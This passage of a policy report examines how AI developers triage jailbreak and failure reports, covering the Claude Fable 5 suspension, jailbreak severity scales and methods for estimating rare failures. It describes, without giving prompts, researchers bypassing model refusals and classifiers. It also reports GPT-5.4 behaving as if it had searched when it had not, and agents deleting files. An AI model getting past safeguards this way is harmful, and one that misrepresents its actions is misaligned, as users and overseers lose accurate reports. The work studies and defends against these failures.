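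With one example of each type of attack, the best method cut the success rate of those types by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of variants that the filter had never seen by 93.6%, and the filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, an average of 12% of attacks on the improved filter succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full number.

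These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are obsolete and attackers have had two years to find other methods. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave still relied on the idea in their 2026 reply to Google. Peng and colleagues themselves warned that rapid response may not be enough if a single answer can cause great harm, because the developer may learn of the jailbreak too late.

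The experiment supports asking for a working prompt, but it is evidence against demanding proof that the failure is general before starting a repair. The developer can generate variants on its own systems instead of asking an outsider to collect dangerous answers. The reporter may not even need to send the prompt, since a session identifier could be enough for staff to find it in the logs.

### When a report is worth checking

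A developer can't investigate everything, so it needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest is to investigate a report when the probability that it is valid, multiplied by the loss that acting on it would avert, exceeds the cost of triage:

p × L > C

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports, of which 5% are valid, and spends $400 checking each one. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Checking them all costs $400,000, or $8,000 for each of the 50 valid reports. The developer then starts requiring proof, which removes 90% of the invalid reports but also 30% of the valid ones, because the people who sent them can't or won't supply it.

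| | Without the proof rule | With the proof rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid reports to check | 950 | 95 |
| Valid reports to check | 50 | 35 |
| Total to check | 1,000 | 130 |
| Cost at $400 each | $400,000 | $52,000 |
| Cost per valid report | $8,000 | About $1,490 |

Under the proof rule, the developer no longer reads 870 reports, which saves $348,000 at $400 each. Only 15 of those reports (about 1.7%) are valid, so finding each one would cost $23,200. The rule therefore pays only if losing a valid report costs less than that on average.

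For most flaws, this is a good bargain for the developer. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear does far less than $23,200 of damage, and so do many minor software bugs. The saving is also larger if checking costs more than $400, as it may for serious problems. In a survey of 111 security leaders, HackerOne (2026) found that validating a critical finding took 30 hours on average.

The result depends heavily on how well the rule filters reports. If AI tools let people attach a plausible exploit to a bad report, so that the rule removes only half of the invalid reports, the saving falls to $196,000 and the break-even point to about $13,000. The same tools could help honest reporters meet the requirement. If the rule then lost only five valid reports instead of 15, the break-even point would rise to $38,400.

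Catastrophic failures change the answer. A weapons jailbreak leads to an attack only if someone finds it, uses it and succeeds, so a report of one may not avert an attack. Suppose, though, that ignoring the report adds a one in 100,000 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The report is then worth $100,000, more than four times the break-even point. If just four of the 15 lost reports were like this and the rest were worthless, the proof rule would cost more than it saved. Even if a specialist charged $20,000 to assess such a report, the developer should pay whenever the report had more than a one in five chance of being valid.

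If the developer required proof for minor failures but waived it for potentially catastrophic ones, reporters would learn to claim catastrophes. Reporters already exaggerate, and Stenberg says it is basically unheard of for one to understate a problem. As false claims became more common, each claim of catastrophe would be less likely to be valid, until checking them was no longer worthwhile.

A quick first look can limit this problem. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl's maintainers could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. AI can make a first look cheaper. Elastic's AI system assesses a typical report for about $2 and agreed with the company's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports, although a person still makes every final decision. At that price, assessing the 870 reports that the proof rule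 turned away would cost about $1,740. A system that misses some valid reports might still find more of them than a rule that rejects them all unread. However, Elastic's system assesses software flaws, and an AI system might be less reliable on chemistry.

The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. Most of the damage from a weapons attack would fall on people who have no connection to the developer. If the developer expected to bear only 1% of the damage, the $100,000 report would be worth $1,000 to the company, and requiring proof would again seem worthwhile. A developer that counts only its own losses can therefore apply the rule correctly and still demand more proof than the public would want.

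### Who should pay for checking

Laszka and colleagues used an economic model to work out how a company can get reporters to check their own findings. In the model, a reporter spends time t looking for flaws and time v checking them. The search produces D(t) possible flaws, of which a fraction Φ are real. The company pays a bounty b for each valid report, and each unit of the reporter's time is worth W. The reporter's gain is:

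b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

In this formula, time spent checking only reduces the reporter's payoff, so the reporter does best by not checking at all. A reporter with ten possible flaws, two of them real, earns two bounties whether they send all ten or first spend a week identifying the real ones. If they send all ten, the company pays to process the eight bad reports too.

Laszka and colleagues compared three ways to reduce invalid reports. A company can accept reports only from people whose past reports were mostly valid, or limit how many reports each person sends. They proposed the third, a validation reward, in which the company raises its bounties but deducts a sum for every invalid report. Reporters then keep checking their findings as long as the deductions they expect to avoid are worth more than their time.

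In simulations where reporters were equally good at checking, the accuracy requirement raised the company's net benefit by up to 70%, the validation reward by 69% and the limit on numbers by 55%. When the researchers added a group who were worse at checking, the gains fell to 31% for the accuracy requirement, 52% for the validation reward and 13% for the limit. The validation reward then did best because it let people who could check with little effort do a lot of the checking and left more of the remaining checking to the company. These percentages come from assumed values, not from data on real bounties, but Laszka and colleagues say other reasonable values gave similar patterns.

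These results favor the validation reward when reporters differ in skill, but Laszka and colleagues warn that both it and the accuracy requirement may deter people from looking for flaws at all if bounties are too low. A rule that every report must come with proof is close to an accuracy requirement of 100%, and it leaves all the checking to the reporter. In the model, when reporters were equally skilled, the company's benefit peaked at a required accuracy of 74% and hardly fell beyond that. Demanding full proof from professional bug hunters may therefore do a company little harm, but a nurse or teacher who happens to find a dangerous answer can't check it nearly as easily.

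The model fits dangerous AI failures less well in other ways. People report jailbreaks without pay, although the model predicts that nobody will look for flaws without a bounty. If an unpaid reporter sends false reports, the company has no payment to reduce, but it could limit that person's future reports. The model also counts only a report's value to the company and has no term for harm that checking the report might do.

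### Reasons to leave a report unanswered

Developers may also have a reason to avoid good evidence. If someone uses a model to hurt people, the victims might sue the developer for negligence (failing to take reasonable care). Their case would be stronger if they could show that the developer had known about the failure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that developers have a perverse incentive to leave jailbreak reports unacknowledged.

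The company's legal incentive works against its engineers' interests. Engineers need a working exploit to make a repair, but it is also much better evidence of what the company knew than a vague complaint. A high burden of proof could suit a cautious lawyer, because the company could close a report as unproven without establishing whether it was true.

Liability also makes more reports worth checking, because a developer that expects to pay for the damage has more to gain from preventing it, which raises L in the decision rule. Ignoring a report may not protect the company either. The email and the automated reply are evidence that the report arrived, and a jury might think worse of a company that never opened a warning than of one that investigated and fell short.

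There is little evidence that this fear affects how developers treat reports. The scholars' warning was about companies' own records of risk, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that it also applies to reports from outsiders. They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, as a sign that developers worry about liability. OpenAI backed away from that position after a public backlash, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. The testimony suggests that OpenAI cared about its legal exposure, but not that it or any other developer has ignored a report to limit that exposure. Reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is understaffed.

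## The Claude Fable 5 dispute over an unproved report

In June 2026, Anthropic examined a report that outsiders had got past the safeguards on its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, and concluded that the problem was minor. US officials thought otherwise, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide the day after the officials heard about the report. Both sides accepted that the model had produced the reported output, but they disagreed about whether it was dangerous and what should happen until that was settled.

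### From release to suspension

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work. Anthropic wrote at the launch that models of this class "present significant risks". A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

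Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots as evidence. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. In the company's view, Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. By its standard, a true jailbreak would have to get past those classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

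Under this definition, a finding counts as a jailbreak only if it meets the highest level of proof, real help toward harm. By June 30, Anthropic was using the word for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including "minor" jailbreaks that are very unlikely to do harm. Pliny's genuine screenshots might have qualified under the looser definition, since training a model to refuse is also a safeguard. Outsiders didn't necessarily accept the company's distinction. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) treated the bypass as an established fact in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

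Pliny's claim did not lead to the suspension. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had separately found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the news then reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, although Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

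Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a license, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reports that a script testing access every minute stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

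### The disagreement about the evidence

That night, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the government's case as "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The phrase describes only the evidence that officials had given the company. Anthropic had also reviewed a written report that it believed was behind the directive, and a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a bypass.

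David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's version the next day. He said a "highly credible" partner, trusted by both Anthropic and the government, had found the jailbreak. He also said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks thought it was hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon.

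Sacks judged the jailbreak by what the safeguards were meant to protect, while Anthropic judged it by what the researchers had obtained. Neither method is complete. Getting past one safeguard may not unlock everything the model can do, and Anthropic says many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behavior. But a harmless result may also reflect a cautious test, since trying a technique only on easy tasks can't show whether it would work on hard ones.

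Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic sent it to her privately and asked for her opinion. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 at first refused to look for the flaws. The researchers got past the refusal and then, with several manual steps, turned the model's output into scripts for testing repairs. She concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and shouldn't count as a bypass, and that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

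Moussouris's assessment carries weight because she has decades of experience with vulnerability reports and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticizing. She told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her to read the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so they too took a position without seeing the evidence.

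Anthropic published its own tests on June 30, having found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, the Amazon researchers had also gotten Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but three of the eight models came from other companies, so Amazon or the government could repeat that part of the test without relying on Anthropic.

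Against the five levels of proof, the Amazon report showed a bypass. Anthropic could evidently repeat it, since the company later trained a filter against it and measured how often the filter worked. The evidence didn't show that the technique was general. On the top level, uplift, Anthropic's comparison counts against the report, but only for the tasks it covered. Known and planted flaws are a safe choice for a demonstration, but they are also the flaws that other tools are most likely to find. Tests on them don't show whether the same technique would have helped someone find a vulnerability that no other model could.

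### Other grounds for the directive

The government may have had more evidence than the Amazon report. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order, because no such review was required. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement by notifying a company directly, as the Harvard Law Review explains.

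News reports suggest other motives. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over the military's use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were driving the decision.

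Anthropic's response to the report seems to have mattered as well. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if the company had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Nobody can test that claim now. If it is right, a provisional fix would have prevented the suspension, even though Anthropic was confident the report was minor.

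### Restoration

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the controls. Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models on June 30, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the end of an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

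Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. If she and Anthropic are right about the original report, users continue to have harmless requests blocked because of a fix for something that gave attackers nothing new.

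### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne channel for reports.

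Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get an initial level. The first two columns below summarize Anthropic's definitions. The other two list what a reporter or grader would have to show, as inferred from those definitions.

| Axis | What earns a high score | Evidence needed | Harmful output needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, beyond what existing tools offer | The model's answers, and results from other tools on the same task | Yes |
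| Breadth of capability gain | One technique that works on many targets or kinds of attack | Successes on several different tasks | Yes, usually several examples |
| Ease of weaponization | Little skill or effort between knowing the technique and running an attack | Number of attempts, skill required, and how much work the model did | Partly, because someone has to confirm that the attack would work |
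| Discoverability | A technique that is public or easy to find | Where it has appeared and how long it took to find | No |

Capability gain is scored first, and a score of zero means a rating of CJS-0 with no further grading. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while an attack example like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's findings, the Amazon report would also rate CJS-0.

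Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that the rating also depends on the date. A jailbreak that lets a model find that flaw receives CJS-0 today but would have received a higher rating in December 2021. An accurate rating can therefore become outdated as other tools improve, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

Because the baseline is other models, if several companies' public models all gave attackers the same dangerous help, jailbreaking one more model to get it would add nothing and rate CJS-0, even if the models together were causing great harm. That may be reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is less reasonable as a measure of whether the public is safe.

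The zero rule also makes the scale hard to use on an incomplete report. Someone who describes a bypass but withholds the output gives graders no direct evidence of capability gain. If graders treat an unmeasured gain as zero, they will close the report, possibly wrongly. If they treat it as unknown, they have to run the technique themselves, which shifts the burden of proof from the reporter to the developer.

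Rating discoverability requires no dangerous material, but it can penalize responsible reporters. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on this axis, while a public one gets the top score. This makes sense as a measure of risk, but it could discourage confidentiality if a company tied payments to the scale. Graders may raise a rating above the calculated level for reasons such as the lack of a quick fix, but they may never lower it.

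Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. CVSS gave people a common language, but many organizations used the score alone to decide what to fix, without considering whether attackers were exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system mattered. The newsletter argues that jailbreak ratings should reflect where a model is running, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. It also questions whether people will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates, and favors an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the newsletter's author is a founding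 member of that project.

### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of them overlap with Anthropic's. "Universality" is close to breadth, except that CNAS also considers whether a jailbreak works outside cybersecurity. Much like capability gain, "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the content is and gives little weight to what people can already get elsewhere. "Diffusion" covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, so it combines discoverability with part of Anthropic's ease of weaponization.

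The fourth, "depth", has no equivalent on Anthropic's scale. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single exchange from one that lasts through a long conversation or hours of work by an agent. A reporter could often demonstrate depth with a harmless task that the model is supposed to refuse, because the evidence is how long the bypass lasts. Universality could be tested this way to some extent, but unlocks can't, because someone has to examine the dangerous content. CNAS doesn't require the assessment to end if there is no new capability, so an incomplete report could still receive a partial rating.

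CNAS also wants to change who does the testing. CAISI and the NSA would run a permanent process to take in new jailbreak reports, reproduce the attack and variants of it, and try them on models from across the industry. The same officials would assess severity, share information within the government and authorize public disclosure. Depending on their assessment, the response could range from patching the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access.

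Such a process would have addressed the main question about Fable 5, whether weaker models could do the same thing. Anthropic said on June 12 that they could, but officials had no settled procedure for checking this before they acted. People who report failures would have less to prove, because government staff would reproduce the failure and make the comparisons. But they might lose some control over publication, and the government may not look impartial when it investigates a developer with which it has other disputes.

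### Acting before the proof is complete

The suspension affected many people and organizations. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, and a British member of Parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. A developer has reason to disclose as little as possible if it expects an admission to take its product off the market.

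Waiting for complete proof could have done more harm if the report had been serious. Anthropic, Amazon and the government needed about two weeks to review the evidence, even with their full attention. Skilled attackers can work faster. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's account, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

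The rule for deciding whether to check a report also works for deciding whether to act on one, if the cost of the response replaces the cost of triage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious jailbreak would do $1 billion of damage while experts studied it, and that either an emergency filter or a full suspension would stop it. The filter would cost $2 million in blocked legitimate work, and the suspension would cost $300 million. The filter is worthwhile if the chance that the report is serious is more than 0.2%. If nobody can build a filter in time, suspension is worthwhile only if that chance is more than 30%.

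On these figures, a credible description from a trusted partner would easily justify the filter, but officials would want much better evidence before ordering a suspension. The Fable 5 dispute moved quickly to suspension. Anthropic wouldn't withdraw the model over what it considered a minor finding, and the government gave it 90 minutes, which was probably too short to train and test a new classifier.

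The reporter's standing also affected how much proof was enough. Amazon's chief executive could reach the Treasury secretary in a day, and the company's evidence concerned software flaws that other models could find. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply to screenshots that concerned a chemical weapon. A government intake process might have had those screenshots tested if it accepted reports from individuals, but CNAS does not specify whether it would.

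## Failures that cannot be repeated on demand

Anthropic could evidently repeat what Amazon's researchers had done to Fable 5, so the argument was about how much it mattered. Other failures may not recur even when the developer's staff follow an accurate report exactly. The demand for a working exploit comes from software security, where the same input to the same version of a program usually has the same effect. AI models are less consistent, and some of their failures involve no exploit.

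### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and uses these probabilities to pick one at random. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most likely token, but its answers still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time when researchers repeated identical prompts at this setting.

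Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the small difference can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the answer. A reporter cannot control how many other people are using the service.

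The model may also have changed since the failure. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), cloud providers may release a new version under the same model name without telling users. Other parts of a product can change too. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes that affected different users at different times. One change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug caused it to be cleared on every later turn, so the model no longer had its reasons for earlier steps.

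At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated changes made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding its cause took over a week. These faults made the product worse without making it dangerous, but a dangerous failure that appeared only in resumed sessions could be just as hard to reproduce.

Failures by AI agents are even harder to reproduce, because agents' behavior depends on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. One task can involve hundreds of interactions with them, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Rebuilding the exact surroundings may be infeasible, and a test on the live system could repeat the damage. The researchers had a second model imitate the missing systems. At first, a checking model mistook the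 imitation for the real record only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model had the original record, a matching copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A developer with the same material could attempt a similar replay of a reported failure.

### Failures with no attacker

An agent may delete a customer's files during an ordinary task, or a chatbot may encourage a distressed person to self-harm. Nobody attacked either system, so the person reporting the failure has no exploit to send. The chatbot's reply may also depend on weeks of earlier conversation or on what a memory feature has stored about the user, and staff can't recreate that context by pasting in the last message.

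Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats such failures separately from security vulnerabilities, which its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) defines as reproducible flaws that malicious people could exploit and that have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about security vulnerabilities before it publishes. It classes manipulation, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), mental health problems and the sexual grooming of minors as behavioral flaws. For these, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice, considering whether a fix exists and whether public knowledge would help people choose safer products.

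The FLARE-AI reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built asks separately whether a flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. A reporter can answer no to the second question and still continue with the form. OpenAI's 50% rule covers only hijacked agents.

### The odds of seeing a rare failure

If a failure has the same probability p on every try, and the tries are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in n tries is:

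1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small values of p, a 95% chance of seeing the failure takes about 3/p tries.

| Chance of failure per try | Chance of seeing it in 10 tries | Chance of seeing it in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.1% | 1% | About 30,000 |

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations on average, someone who tests for it 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing. Yet across 100 million daily conversations, it would occur about 10,000 times. A verdict of "not reproducible" therefore means little without the number of tries. If staff try 20 times and see nothing, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

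A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean that every conversation carries the same tiny risk, or that one conversation in 10,000 contains something that makes the model fail nearly every time. In the second case, staff may see the failure on their first try if they have the whole conversation, but they may never see it if they have only a summary.

### When a threshold is reasonable

A bypass that works 20% of the time would not meet a required success rate of 50%, but anyone who tried it ten times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attack were text planted on a web page that 1,000 agents read, it would hijack about 200 of them.

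Borderline results also depend on luck. In a ten-try test, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and appearing to qualify. An attack with a true rate of 50% has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

Requiring failures to recur at a minimum rate makes repairs easier to check. If a failure used to occur half the time, five runs without it are good evidence that a fix worked, whereas a 1-in-10,000 failure would need about 30,000. A minimum rate is also reasonable for setting payments when a reporter claims to have a reliable technique and each success does little harm. It is much less reasonable if one success could be catastrophic, or if the reporter can't repeat the event, such as when the agent has already deleted the files. For dangerous bypasses, a developer could instead require one confirmed success in a stated number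 of tries, and allow more tries as the potential harm increases.

### Estimating rare behavior from small samples

Developers can measure failures that are too rare to find in a few tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of requests to estimate the worst result in a much larger one. They measured how likely each request in the small set was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refused. They then took the ten highest probabilities, rescaled them so that they fell roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests, and extended the line to forecast the result for the larger set.

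The researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000. Their misuse forecasts, which concerned dangerous chemicals and biological substances, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is coarse, but enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and the Claude models tested are now old. The method also relies on later requests resembling the test set, although attackers can change their approach.

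A newer method needs fewer samples for each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times more likely to come from that model than from the original. The original's estimated rate is then 100/500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 5,000. In experiments, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), so developers can use it on their own models but outsiders usually can't.

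Angell and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% when each request was repeated 10,000 times. Paraphrasing one request raised the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Staff who paraphrase a reporter's prompt instead of copying it could therefore miss a real failure.

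Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model behaves in extreme ways using only its answers. They generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behavior, search nearby prompts for even more extreme behavior, and multiply the proportions kept at each stage. Three stages that each keep a tenth would imply a rate of 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long output. They did not test dangerous content, and because their prompts are artificial, the rates don't show how often real users would see the behavior.

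To predict how often a new model would fail after release, Williams and colleagues cut real ChatGPT conversations off before a reply, had the model write that reply, and counted the failures. The predicted rates generally tracked the rates after release, with one large exception. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They mostly attribute the gap to differences between the test environment and the live product. If OpenAI's own simulation can underestimate a failure 21-fold, a failed attempt to reproduce a report in a test environment is weak evidence that the report is false.

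Simulation also misses the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. At 100 million conversations a day, it would occur about ten times daily, so users may well see it before the developer does.

Users who report such a failure can't reasonably be expected to measure how often it happens. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts it, "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Their transcripts could still help the developer measure it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways to generate realistic examples of rare behavior and found that no earlier training method beat simply collecting genuine examples and training the model on them.

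### The Bugcrowd data-leak case

In a case published on Bugcrowd in 2026, rerunning a prompt could not have settled whether the failure occurred. The account comes from the reporter alone. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) writes that ChatGPT produced what looked like another person's medical information during ordinary use. A reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact, and a follow-up was marked as a duplicate. After a further report, the program reopened the case, and the reviewer said an internal review had validated an underlying issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, the report received the top priority rating, and Uzonyi received $2,000.

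Uzonyi argues that triagers couldn't tell a real leak from a hallucination. The two can look identical in a transcript, and repeating the prompt may not distinguish them. A real leak might not recur if it depended on what another user was doing at that moment, and a model might hallucinate the same record twice. Someone has to compare the information with the company's stored data to find out whether it belonged to a real person.

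The account is inconsistent about whether that happened. According to its abstract, OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user. According to a later passage, OpenAI did not confirm this, or that the output contained personal or health information. OpenAI acknowledged only that the output "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to the conversation. The case is therefore good evidence that triage can close a report of a real flaw, but it only weakly supports the claim that anyone's medical records leaked.

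Uzonyi recommends that a reviewer with access to server logs check such reports before anyone closes them. That would be sensible even if the records in this case were invented, because the check could have shown that they were. Uzonyi also regards detailed, consistent personal data as a reason to investigate. It may be, but it doesn't prove the data is real, since models can invent convincing names, dates and diagnoses.

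### Evidence that can replace repetition

A timestamp helps staff work out which model version, filters and experiments were active during the failure. In the Claude Code case, a complaint about forgetfulness on April 5 would fit the idle-session bug, which Anthropic introduced on March 26 and fixed on April 10. The same complaint on March 20 would need another explanation.

With a full conversation record, staff can keep the messages before the failure fixed, as Williams and colleagues did, and generate the next reply 1,000 times. If 20 of the replies are dangerous, staff have measured a 2% failure rate without asking the reporter to repeat anything. The record should include any stored memories and uploaded files and, for an agent, every action and its result.

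Server logs can confirm that a failure happened even if nobody can reproduce it, but privacy rules may keep engineers from reading them. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation that its controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. People who report a failure can help by submitting the conversation as feedback, or by providing its identifier and permission to inspect it.

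Several independent reports can be convincing even if none is convincing alone. As a made-up example, suppose a developer thinks a strange failure has a 5% chance of being real, and that each report is ten times more likely if the failure is real than if it isn't. One report raises the chance to 34%, two raise it to 84% and three to 98%. Reports from three accounts run by one person count only once, as do reports from three people repeating a viral post. Programs that close later reports as duplicates should still count the independent ones. Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples enabled it to find and fix the Claude Code faults.

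The rarest failures may never produce enough reports for this to work. If one affected user in 1,000 files a report, a failure that happens 10,000 times a day produces ten reports a day. A failure that happens ten times a day produces one report about every 100 days, so the developer may have to decide what to do based on a single conversation and its logs.

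## What dangerous material a working exploit leaves behind

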